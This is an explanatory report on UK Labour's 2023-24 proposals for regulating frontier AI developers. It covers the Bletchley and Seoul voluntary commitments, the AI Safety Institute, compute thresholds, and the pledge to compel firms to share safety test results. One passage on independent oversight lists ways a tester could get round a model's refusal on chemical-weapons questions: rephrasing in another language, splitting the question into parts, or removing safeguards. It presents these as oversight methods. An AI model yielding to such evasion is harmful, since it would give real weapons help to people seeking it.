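# Labour's frontier AI proposals in opposition and their route into the 2024 manifesto and King's Speech

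## The voluntary agreements Labour proposed to replace

In 2023 and 2024 the UK Labour Party, then in opposition, proposed legal duties for the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. A company would have to tell the government before training a model above a set level of capability, test the model's safety under independent oversight, and give the government the results. The Conservative government sought some of the same information from the same companies through agreements that no court could enforce. Labour announced its alternative in November 2023 and included a short version in its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, which it won. In its first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, the new government said it intended to legislate but named no bill.

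Some voluntary agreements were already in place, but they amounted to rather less than the official announcements suggested. How much difference Labour's proposed duties would have made depends on what those agreements already did.

### Frontier AI

Developers build modern AI models by training them, which means automatically adjusting them on very large amounts of data until they perform well. If the data is broad enough, the result is a foundation model, which other companies can adapt to many uses, such as drafting letters or sorting job applications. Frontier AI refers to the most capable of these models. For their 2023 summit on AI safety, ministers used a definition that covers general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced models. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) keeps that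 definition. Wiggin's *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on Emerging Processes*, a law firm's note from around the time of the summit, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples and contrasts them with a chess program.

Because this definition refers to "today's" models, a model at the frontier in 2023 is unlikely to be there in 2026. That is awkward for a law, though not for a description of the field, because a company needs to know before it starts training whether a duty applies to it. In the same 2024 document, the government tentatively proposed a capability threshold that officials could update. They would estimate how capable a model would be from the computing power used in training and its scores on tests in risky subject areas. Ministers thought the two measures together predicted capability reasonably well for the time being, and that they might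 need more than one threshold.

### Promises, guidance and legal duties

A voluntary commitment is a public promise, and in practice the company that makes it decides what it means and whether it has been kept. If the company breaks the promise, newspapers may report it and ministers may complain, but regulators cannot fine the company and courts cannot order it to comply.

Guidance is advice from a public body, often on how to comply with an existing law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has updated its guidance on how that law applies to AI. Ignoring the guidance is not itself an offence, but a company that does so may well have broken data protection law, in which case the ICO can issue an enforcement notice, a legal order to change what the company is doing. Guidance has very little force without a statute behind it, and in 2023 there was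 no statute on frontier AI.

A statutory duty comes from an Act of Parliament. The UK already had one that applied to some AI products. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which ministers planned to bring into effect in 2024, bars makers of AI-enabled smart speakers, for example, from selling them to British customers without minimum security measures. The Act that creates such a duty, or regulations made under it, must give someone the power to enforce it and set a consequence for breaking it. An Act that told companies to share test results but did neither would not be much stronger than a promise.

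Putting something on a *statutory footing* means basing it on an Act of Parliament. In this debate the phrase covers two proposals. Parliament could require companies to take part in safety testing, or it could give the government's testing body its own legal existence and powers. It could do either without the other.

### The 2023 white paper

The Conservative approach began with a white paper, a document in which a government sets out policy before (or instead of) legislating. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It contained five principles:

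- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

Existing regulators would interpret these principles in their own fields: the ICO for personal data, the Competition and Markets Authority for competition, and the medicines regulator for AI in medical devices. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in a summary two days later, *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023), that there was no new legislation or regulator.

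The principles were non-statutory, so they placed no new legal duty on companies or regulators. Many respondents to the government's consultation saw advantages in a legal duty on regulators. Ministers kept the principles non-statutory for the time being and asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024.

The government reasoned that risk depends mostly on how AI is used. A model that recommends films and a model that reads chest X-rays need different rules even if the software is similar, and the medicines regulator knows more about X-rays than a new AI regulator would. This argument is sensible for most AI but works badly for frontier developers, as the government's own 2024 response illustrates with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it on a foundation model from a developer abroad. The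 tool rejects a well-qualified candidate because the data used to train the foundation model made it discriminatory. Equality law will usually make the accountancy firm liable and, in limited circumstances, may also apply to the software company. The foreign developer was best placed to prevent the problem but is the hardest to hold liable.

The UK government concluded that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that their developers had the least clear legal responsibilities of anyone in the AI supply chain. In February 2024 it still thought binding rules were premature, and it relied on voluntary agreements with frontier developers.

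### The Bletchley testing agreement

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration, a general text about shared risks. A smaller group reached the voluntary testing agreement on the second day. Its official record is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a "chair's statement", which is the host's account of what a session concluded.

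The government participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. China was not among them. The statement names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All were American except the London-based Google DeepMind and the French firm Mistral, so the UK would mostly be using frontier models built elsewhere.

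The central promise was to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. Developers accepted responsibility for designing and running safety tests. Governments accepted a growing role, under local law, in ensuring that models "developed within their countries" were also tested by someone outside the company. They planned to build up public testing teams, work towards shared standards, and share results with other countries where a model would be available, when safe and appropriate.

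The statement's wording is soft throughout. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating, tests "should" take place, and governments "will plan to" share. The accompanying UK government press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, is firmer. In it, countries and companies had "agreed" a plan, and Sunak called it a historic agreement that would end reliance on companies to "mark their own homework". The statement is the better guide to what a company had undertaken to do, though it leaves most of the practical questions open.

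The text does not specify what access a company must give the testers. Using a finished product through the customer interface is much shallower access than studying the model with its safeguards switched off.

*Timing.* Testing should happen before deployment, but there is no minimum period.

*Scope.* The agreement covers "the next generation" of models, with no threshold for deciding which ones belong to it.

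*Consequences.* There is no penalty for staying away, and no rule about what follows if the tests find something alarming.

Suppose a company gives government testers access to a model two days before release, and the day after release they report that it gives real help with cyberattacks. It is hard to find a sentence in the statement that the company has broken, because testing took place before release and the decision to release was always the company's. Refusing all access would have gone against the spirit of the statement, and the government's remedy would have been to say so publicly.

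Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* gives some evidence of how the agreement worked in its first six months. It cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given the government's testers that access. This account is second-hand, and its figure of four does not match the ten names in the statement, so the access pledge may have been a separate, narrower understanding. The UK government had written in February that testing was under way. Both accounts could be true if the early tests were on models already available to the public. When Computer Weekly asked Donelan's department whether voluntary commitments were enough given the access problem, the reply it printed praised the newest commitments and did not address access.

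### The AI Safety Institute

The testers worked for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Sunak launched on the last day of the summit. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that he and Donelan had announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, stayed on as chair. The government promised to keep annual funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the need remained. In 2025 the Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

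The Institute's job was to evaluate advanced models, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its evaluations covered misuse (such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons), harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and the risk of people losing control of a system.

The Institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the Institute is not a regulator and has no responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations are not pass/fail tests, and it does not certify any system as safe, partly because the available methods could not support such a verdict. The Institute also depended on companies for access to their models. The pledge of "priority access" that Sunak had announced earlier in 2023 was to the Taskforce, and in November the government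 wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the Institute. By February 2024 the government was describing the pledge as having been made to the Institute.

If the Institute found a dangerous capability, it could talk to the developer about fixing it and alert the rest of government. It could not demand access to the model, compel the company to disclose its own test results, or delay a release. Ministers had created the Institute inside their department without an Act of Parliament, which was faster, but a later minister could also close it without one.

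### The Seoul commitments

A second summit, which the UK co-hosted with South Korea, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments, including most of the Bletchley companies. The newcomers included Samsung, IBM, the Canadian firm Cohere, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu.ai.

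The Seoul commitments covered how companies would govern themselves, whereas Bletchley had focused on governments testing models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the company would regard a severe risk as intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model came near them. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model, which is a stronger promise than anything in the Bletchley statement.

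But the company sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. It takes advice as appropriate from its "home government", defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI or Anthropic is the US government. Companies may also withhold information from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, although they should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. In the case of the Thursday release, the company would have broken its Seoul promise only if it had judged that the model crossed its own threshold. There were no shared thresholds at the time. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records 27 nations agreeing at the same summit to start developing them.

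### People, documents and dates

An opposition party in the UK appoints a "shadow" for each senior minister. The shadow speaks for the party on that minister's subject and often takes the job if the party wins. Labour made its earliest proposals on frontier AI while Lucy Powell was shadow digital and culture secretary, a post she held for most of 2023. In September 2023 Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, created a separate shadow post for science and technology to match Donelan's department. BusinessCloud reported that the post went to Peter Kyle, previously shadow Northern Ireland secretary, and that Powell became Shadow Leader of the House of Commons. Kyle took over Donelan's department after the election.

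A manifesto sets out for voters, before a general election, what a party would do in government. It has no legal force, but by convention the unelected House of Lords does not block a bill that carries out one of the winning party's manifesto promises.

The government writes the King's Speech, which the monarch reads aloud to open a session of Parliament. It sets out the laws that ministers plan for that session. Including a proposal in the speech doesn't change the law, because Parliament still has to pass a bill.

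The main dates are these:

- **29 March 2023:** Donelan presents the AI white paper.
- **September 2023:** Kyle becomes shadow technology secretary.
- **2 November 2023:** Governments and companies announce the voluntary testing agreement at Bletchley Park, and Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute.
- **February 2024:** The government publishes its response to the white paper consultation. Kyle tells the BBC that Labour would make companies share their test results by law.
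- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments.
- **13 June 2024:** Labour publishes its manifesto.
- **5 July 2024:** Sunak leaves office after Labour's landslide, as TIME reported, and Starmer begins forming a government with Kyle as technology secretary.
- **17 July 2024:** The King reads the new government's first King's Speech.

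## Licences and advance reporting in Labour's 2023 proposals

The testing that governments and companies agreed on at Bletchley can begin only once a model exists. Labour wanted some control over companies before that point, and in 2023 its shadow ministers proposed licences and advance reporting as two ways to get it.

Under a licensing system, a company must get permission from a public body before it builds a model. The body can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions, and a company that trains without a licence breaks the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. Under advance reporting, the company may build what it likes but must tell the government before it starts. It breaks the law only if it fails to report or gives false information.

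Suppose a company plans to start a training run in March, and officials think it is careless about safety. If the company needs a licence, officials can delay the run until it improves. If it only has to report the run in advance, the warning lets officials prepare testers, ask awkward questions and brief a minister, but the run still starts in March. Advance reporting is therefore considerably weaker, but it is also much easier to operate, because officials do not have to judge whether a model that doesn't exist yet will be safe. In 2023 the government's AI Safety Institute would not certify even finished models as safe.

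A requirement to report a training run in advance is effectively a licensing requirement if the company must then wait sixty days and a minister can forbid the run during that time.

### Powell's licence proposal

Lucy Powell, then shadow digital and culture secretary, proposed licences in an interview with the Guardian on 5 June 2023. In remarks quoted by Fox News, she said she was worried about the lack of any regulation of large language models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT and can be built into other companies' tools. She wanted rules on how developers build, manage and control the models, rather than outright bans on particular technologies. She gave medicines and nuclear power as examples of licensed fields and wanted the same approach for AI, where "you have to have a license in order to build these models".

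Medicines and nuclear power are an awkward pair of precedents for AI licensing, because British law controls them at different stages. A company needs a site licence before it builds a nuclear reactor. A drug company needs separate permission to run trials on people, but it needs its main licence only before it sells the medicine. If AI were regulated like nuclear power, a company would need permission before training a model, whereas if it were regulated like medicines, the company would need permission only before release.

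Powell's words to the Guardian fit the nuclear pattern. Later that month she told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that there was no accountability or auditing of how developers built these models, or of whose data they used. She described a regulator that would scrutinise models before release, to deal with copyright violations and algorithmic discrimination before they affected the public. This is closer to how medicines are regulated. The difference matters a lot to a developer, because a refusal before release would lose it everything it had spent on the model, while a refusal before training would only stop a plan.

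Powell left most of the design open. The Spectator's *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023) recounted that she had suggested an arm's-length body (a public body that ministers do not run day to day) could run the licensing regime. When Sarah Montague asked her on the BBC's World at One that week how the framework would function, Powell said she did not have all the answers and would quickly convene a group to draw up "guard rails". She did not say which models would need a licence, what an applicant would have to prove, or what would happen to models already on the market. It is also unclear how a British licence to build would apply to a model that an American company trains in the United States and offers to British customers online.

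The reception was fairly poor. Montague asked why Labour had said so little about AI before if it was so worried, and whether Rishi Sunak, who was in Washington to discuss the subject with President Biden, was already doing what Powell wanted. Asked whether she had used ChatGPT, Powell replied that it had refused to write her jokes about the Conservative Party. The Spectator complained that Labour habitually promised to do things better without explaining how, though it conceded that most MPs knew no more about AI than Powell did.

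Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, was less critical, telling Tech Monitor that both parties' ideas were probably "signals of intent" and not yet worked-out policies. He did not think the government's white paper was so terrible, and was more concerned that ministers had given regulators too little money to carry it out.

Starmer had not yet rearranged his team to match Sunak's new science and technology department, so it was unclear who spoke for Labour on AI. Tech Monitor reported that party insiders accused Powell of "freelancing" on the subject. She was the shadow minister who talked about AI most, and licensing was her public position, but it is hard to say how far it was ever Labour policy. The party had promised a digital policy paper for May that might have settled the matter, but it had still not appeared in June.

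### What Starmer and the party would sign up to

Keir Starmer spoke at London Tech Week on 13 June, eight days after Powell's interview. In extracts his office released the night before, which appear in LBC's *Put ‘public good’ at heart of AI and new tech* (2023), he promised "good regulation" in general terms and did not mention licences. Tech Monitor reported that he went further on stage, saying that foundation models needed regulation, that this required international as well as British leadership, and that there would have to be "an overarching regulatory framework of some sort". The report adds that this could include a licensing regime, but that remark seems to be the reporter's, not Starmer's.

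So Starmer agreed with Powell that the gap was at the level of the underlying models, but did not commit to her remedy. LBC's *Starmer says UK needs to be prepared for ‘rapid change’ with AI* (2023) quotes him saying that the country was "nowhere near" where it needed to be on regulation and should "fast-forward" it, because the effects on jobs could come within 12 to 18 months. Asked about a threat like the one in the film *Terminator 2*, he said he was "much more grounded than that", but acknowledged a risk from misinformation.

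The other frontbenchers had similar worries. Powell had spoken to the Guardian about bias, discrimination and surveillance, and about economic disruption on the scale of the factory closures of the 1970s and 1980s. Chi Onwurah, a shadow minister for science, had told the Trades Union Congress in April that her constituents felt technology was something "being done to them by opaque algorithms". Labour talked about work and fairness that summer, while talk of catastrophe came mostly from the government's side. On the day of Powell's interview, Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans".

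The party's formal policy was more cautious than either Starmer or Powell had been. Labour makes its long-term programme through the National Policy Forum, in which party members, trade unions and elected representatives agree a set of documents for the annual conference to approve. A separate meeting then decides which parts go into the manifesto. An introductory passage in Labour's *National Policy Forum Final Policy Documents* lists AI among the technologies in which the UK could be a global player, given a policy framework that encourages innovation "while providing vital safeguards".

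LabourList (2023), a news site about the party, set out the more specific commitments in a summary published before the October conference. Labour would take a principles-based approach to AI, act quickly to set standards for safe and responsible use, and build "the world's most competent regulatory environment for AI and automation". It would "explore whether" the companies that make foundation models should also be regulated.

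That verb is weak, given that Starmer had already told a conference that foundation models needed regulating. The timetable is probably part of the reason. The forum's drafts had gone out to representatives in May, before Powell's interview, and the forum settled the final text at a meeting in Nottingham in July. Some of the wording was older. In March, Labour for the Long Term, a group that lobbies the party on long-range risks, had quoted the ambition in Labour's industrial strategy to have the world's most competent regulatory environment.

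Labour for the Long Term's *Submissions to the 2023 National Policy Forum* (2023) asked Labour to consider a law requiring companies to assess the impact of their AI systems on society. It also proposed more money for regulators such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and a fund to give researchers and civil society groups access to computing power, because cutting-edge models already cost tens of millions of dollars to train. These were sensible ideas for AI in general, but they did not include licences or a threshold either, and none would have given the government notice that a company was about to train an unusually powerful model.

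### The announcement of 2 November 2023

Peter Kyle, shadow technology secretary since September, announced Labour's new position on the closing day of the Bletchley summit. The press carried it in slightly different versions. The fullest is in Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023), which lists three requirements for companies developing frontier AI:

- to report the intent to train models beyond certain capabilities
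- to test models for safety under independent oversight
- to maintain tough information security protections

*Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (Lloyd, 2023), published in the Independent the same evening, listed the reporting and testing duties but left out information security. Three weeks later, Dawood's *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?* in the New Statesman again included all three, and described the security requirement as a way to limit the unintended spread of dangerous technology. The press reports do not give a figure for the threshold, name the overseer or mention a penalty.

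The Morning Star reported Kyle's promise that Labour would "urgently introduce binding regulation" for the few firms at the frontier. He said that, unchecked, their models could spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons. Since June, Labour had replaced licences with reporting and also changed the scope and rationale of its proposals. Powell had been concerned with large language models in general and with harms such as discrimination, copyright violation and surveillance. Kyle confined the duties to a few companies and justified them mostly by threats to security and democracy, which Sunak's summit also covered.

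Reporters who covered the announcement did not record a reason for the change, but several are plausible. A new shadow minister had taken over, and the summit had made national security the main subject of debate. The United States had also supplied a template three days earlier, on 30 October, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about planned training, the security measures protecting their models, and the results of their own red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Labour's list was very similar. Kyle complained that Sunak had been "left behind by the US and EU", so he was evidently looking at what they were doing.

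Companies usually train small versions of a model and compare the results before scaling up to a giant training run, and they often continue to train a model after releasing it. A duty to report "the intent to train" therefore has to specify when in that process a company must report, which might be when it approves the budget, books the computers or starts the run. Reporting on the first day of the run would give almost no warning, while reporting when the board approves the money might give six months' warning of a run that the company later cancels.

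A further problem is that most of the companies concerned train their models outside the UK. Parliament could put the duty on any company that offers frontier models to British customers, but before training, the company has no model to offer and may not yet know whether it will launch in Britain. American law did not have this difficulty because most of the developers were American.

**Testing under independent oversight.** The company would still run the tests, and an independent overseer would check them. How much this adds depends on what the overseer can see. Suppose a company tests whether its model helps people make chemical weapons by asking it blunt questions in English, and reports that the model refused them all. An overseer who only reads the report will probably be satisfied, but one with access to the model could ask in another language, break the question into innocent-looking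 parts, or try the model with its safeguards switched off. Both arrangements would count as independent oversight, and Labour did not say which it meant.

Labour's proposal was still stricter than the American order on outside checks, because the order required companies to hand over their test results but not to have an outsider check the tests. As reported in the press, Labour's announcement did not explicitly require companies to give their results to the government. Kyle added that requirement in February 2024.

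**Information security.** A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model, remove its safeguards and train it further. A thief would not report anything or submit to oversight, so the other two duties achieve little if the file is easy to steal. This requirement was the least noticed of the three and may well have been the most practical, since a government can check locks, passwords and staff access without predicting what a model will be able to do.

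The proposed duty leaves open how to treat developers who publish their model weights on purpose, as Meta, one of the companies at Bletchley, had done with its Llama models. Dawood's wording, "unintended spread", suggests that Labour had theft and leaks in mind. On that reading, a company could meet the duty by keeping its weights secure until it chose to publish them.

The government did not directly answer the proposal. A spokesperson for Kyle's opposite number, Michelle Donelan, pointed Lloyd to the testing agreement, the new institute and the declaration signed by 28 countries. Sunak had already conceded at his closing press conference that binding rules would probably be needed, but argued that for now it was better to move quickly without legislation. Both parties therefore expected a law but disagreed about when to introduce it.

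Labour's public commitment had moved from licensing to advance reporting, but the party had not ruled out licences. Dawood reported on 24 November that Labour had not decided whether to create a new AI regulator or give powers to an existing one, such as the Information Commissioner's Office. An industry source told her that frontbenchers had discussed licensing, and warned that any scheme would need tiers so that smaller businesses did not lose out.

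### Capability thresholds and computing power

Labour's reporting duty would have applied above a "capability threshold". The phrase reflects what people worry about, since a model's abilities make it dangerous. But it is a poor trigger for a duty that begins before training, because testers cannot find out what a model can do until it has been trained.

Developers can use smaller models to forecast roughly how much better a larger one will be at predicting text. They are much worse at forecasting the particular skills that matter for a safety law, such as finding security holes in software. A company that would rather not report also has an incentive to forecast low, and it would be hard to prove afterwards that it did so dishonestly.

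Legislators have therefore used computing power as a substitute. The measure is the total number of arithmetical operations that the computers perform during training. For a standard language model this comes to roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵ operations. (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.)

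A company must know this number in advance to book the machines. If it has 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run above will take about 87 days. The computation also leaves evidence that officials can check, including electricity bills, chip purchases and cloud contracts. Small companies are unaffected because they cannot afford to come anywhere near the threshold.

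Biden's order (Executive Order 14110) used computing power in this way. It defined the models it covered by their potential for serious harm, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department worked out a better technical test, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 of the best AI chips of the time. As far as outsiders could estimate, no existing model had reached 10²⁶ when Biden signed the order, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

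The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, so Biden could create the duty without new legislation from Congress. President Trump could remove it just as quickly, and he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A Labour duty in an Act of Parliament would have taken longer to create, but a new government would have needed Parliament to repeal it.

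The EU's AI Act has a lower figure and a more careful structure. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal threshold is therefore capability, much like Labour's. The law treats computing power as evidence, and presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

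The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the developer learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing power ahead, the two weeks can start before training has finished, and sometimes before it has begun. The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, using criteria such as test scores and the number of users, and can change the figure as technology advances.

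The run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have required a notice to Brussels but not to Washington. *In the UK’s plans for AI, Brussels still looms large*, published by the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, in July 2024, recommended that any British law define such models as the EU does.

Kyle used both examples against the government. In the Commons on 21 February 2024, he said that the United States and the EU had "already done" mandatory reporting, and asked why Donelan was waiting for a Labour government (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). He was right about the United States at the time, but the EU had not yet formally adopted the AI Act, which its negotiators had agreed on in December 2023. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

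### Two hard cases

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well under both figures. Its training data is unusually good, some of it written by a larger model, and the model finds security holes as well as systems trained with ten times the computing power.

Under the American order the company would have had nothing to report. In the EU, the model does not trigger the presumption, but the Commission can designate it once its abilities become known. Labour's capability threshold, taken literally, covers this model, which is an advantage over counting operations. But the duty was to report the *intent* to train beyond certain capabilities, and the company did not intend or expect to do so, so it would have broken no rule by not reporting. To catch this case, the law would also have to require companies to report promptly when tests on a finished model show abilities above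 the threshold. The government would then find out early in the model's life, though not before training.

This case is likely to become more common with any fixed figure, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing power.

Another company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a training run. The training data contains errors that nobody notices until late, and the model is worse than the one the company released the year before.

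The company would have had to report under the American order, and would have to notify in the EU, where it could argue that the model does not belong in the category. It would also have to report under Labour's wording, because it intended to build a powerful model. In all three cases the government receives a notice about a model that did not need its attention. This means some paperwork for a company that has just spent heavily on computing, and a few hours of work for an official. The notice might even be useful, since officials would learn how often large runs fail.

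The same errors would be much more serious under a licensing scheme. The company with the failed run would have waited months for permission to build something harmless, while the company with the small model could have legally built it without permission. A crude threshold is tolerable if it only triggers a report to the government, but one that decides who may build a model has to be much more accurate than anyone in 2023 knew how to make it. That is a decent reason to prefer advance reporting, whether or not it was Labour's reason.

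## The February 2024 proposal to make firms share safety test results

In a television interview in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, Peter Kyle said that Labour would make companies hand over the results of their safety tests. Officials would learn from advance reporting that a powerful model was coming, but not whether it was dangerous, because the company learns that only later, from its own tests.

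### The Kuenssberg interview

On the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 4 February 2024, Kyle said that lawmakers had been too slow over social media and that Labour would not repeat the mistake with AI. LBC's *I have no hate for Brianna’s killers, says mother* (2024) reported the same day that the programme also interviewed Esther Ghey, the mother of a murdered teenager, who wanted to ban social media apps on under-16s' phones.

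His main promise, quoted in Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*, was to move "from a voluntary code to a statutory code". Labour would make companies doing advanced AI research "release all of the test data" and say what they were testing for. TIME quotes him as saying in the same interview that Labour would compel "those test data results to be released to the government".

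He also said the results would help the AI Safety Institute, then three months old, "reassure the public that independently, we are scrutinising" the most advanced work. The institute was independent of the companies but not of ministers, since it was part of a government department. The reports of the interview do not mention any new legal powers for it. Kyle made that promise on 12 June, when he told London Tech Week that Labour would put the institute on a statutory footing (Davies, 2024, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*).

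Silicon UK and Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* both repeated two of the duties from November, advance reporting and safety tests with independent oversight. Neither mentioned information security, but Lloyd had not mentioned it in November either, so reporters probably left it out, rather than Labour changing its policy.

Kyle was starting a week in the United States, where he planned to meet Anthropic, OpenAI and several of the larger companies that such a law might cover. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative science minister, responded that Labour did "not have a plan" for balancing safety and growth. Within the week, Chi Onwurah, another Labour frontbencher, repeated the promise of urgent, binding rules for a small group of companies. *Labour frontbencher advocates for open source software and regulatory innovation* (Thant, 2024), written for OpenUK,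 quotes her remark.

In the Commons on 21 February, Kyle pressed Michelle Donelan on "mandatory reporting of frontier AI", which could mean notice of training, test results or both. She replied that the government's plan was working and that Britain had the world's first institute doing pre-deployment testing (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). She did not address whether companies should have to report anything. Her claim about testing looked weaker by late April, given the reported problems with access to models before release.

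### What "statutory code" could mean

In British law a statutory code is usually a code of practice that a public body issues under an Act of Parliament, such as the Highway Code. Ignoring the Highway Code's advice is not in itself an offence, although a court can take it into account. Kyle talked about compelling companies by law, so he evidently meant something stronger, an ordinary legal duty backed by a penalty.

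"Voluntary code" was also a loose description of the Bletchley agreement. The core of that agreement was a promise to collaborate on testing, not to hand over every result, so enacting it word for word would not have created the duty that Kyle described on the BBC.

Kyle's later remarks did not settle which of the two he wanted. In June he told London Tech Week that Labour would require frontier companies to "release their safety data", then said the aim was to legislate for standards "already in the voluntary code". He said he did not want to disrupt the code, but that new entrants to the market should know it had a legal foundation. This is an advantage of a law, since companies that did not go to Bletchley have not made the voluntary commitments.

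By the end of the year, Kyle, now a minister, was leaning towards the weaker version. In a November 2024 Financial Times report, reposted on Slashdot as *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, he called the voluntary agreement "a good code" that a bill would make binding. In December he told lawmakers that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once the framework became law, according to Hersey (2024), in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*. Such a bill could have passed without requiring existing signatories to send the government more than they had already agreed to.

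### Four duties behind one headline

Silicon UK's headline was about mandatory testing, while Computing's was about sharing test data. These are different obligations, and the coverage ran together four of them:

- running safety tests
- having someone outside the company check the tests
- handing the results to the government
- publishing the results

A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, it might run excellent tests and keep them secret, or publish an attractive summary of tests that nobody else has looked at.

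On the BBC, Kyle clearly said only that companies must give their test data to the government. This implies that they run tests, but he did not say that they must. The duty to test and the outside check came from the November announcement, and reporters could reasonably include them because Labour had withdrawn neither. Kyle's remark about independent scrutiny suggests that the institute would examine the results it received, but reading a company's results is a much weaker check than repeating its tests.

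The reading that firms would have to publish their test results has the least support. In February, Kyle said they would have to release the data "to the government", and in his account the institute's work would reassure the public without their seeing the results. Much of the coverage quoted "release all of the test data" alone, which sounds like publication, and "release their safety data" in June was similarly ambiguous.

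The demand that companies say what they are testing for got little attention, but it may be the most useful part of the proposal. If a developer submits results on cyberattacks along with a list of the risks it tested for, officials can see whether it also tested for biological weapons. Without the list, they might assume it had done so and found nothing.

### Test data and test results

Kyle used "test data" and "test data results" as if they were the same thing. To an engineer, test data are the materials of a test, such as the questions put to the model, and results are how the model performed on them. If a company asked its model 500 questions about handling dangerous viruses, the questions and marking scheme would be test data. The model's score of 310, compared with an average of 280 for trained biologists, would be a result.

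A government that receives only the results must trust that the questions were hard enough and the marking was fair. If it also has the test materials, it can rerun the test or give it to a rival's model and compare the results. But the materials are much more sensitive than the results. If the questions leak, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, which would make the scores unreliable. A good set of questions about viruses might also help someone who wants to misuse a virus.

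Victor Botev, chief technology officer of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told Computing that nobody knew what data OpenAI was using for "testing and training" GPT-4, and that this might have partly motivated Labour. He wanted AI systems to cite their sources and credit whoever produced the original data. That is a reasonable demand, but nothing Kyle said on the BBC would have required a company to disclose its training data, the text from which a model learns.

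The pledge is most naturally read as covering test results, because Kyle used the word "results" when he described what the law would compel firms to share. A law that literally covered "all of the test data" would have been considerably more intrusive.

### What a working duty would have to settle

Kyle did not publish a text of the proposal. In July 2024, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, still had to rely on his February remarks for a clue to what the new government's legislation might contain. Tim Wright, a partner at the law firm Fladgate, told Computing in February that the plans seemed laudable at first but needed a lot more work to avoid discouraging investment.

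Anyone drafting the requirement would first have to decide which tests count. Kyle's answer was "all", which is probably unworkable because developers run automated checks continually while a model is training, and most show only whether it is still learning. Restricting the duty to safety tests helps, but the boundary is unclear, because a test of a model's programming skill is also evidence of its ability to hack. It would be more practical to list the dangers that matter and require firms to share every result relevant to them. Labour named some dangers in November, including misinformation and help for terrorists building weapons, but did not turn them into a list of tests.

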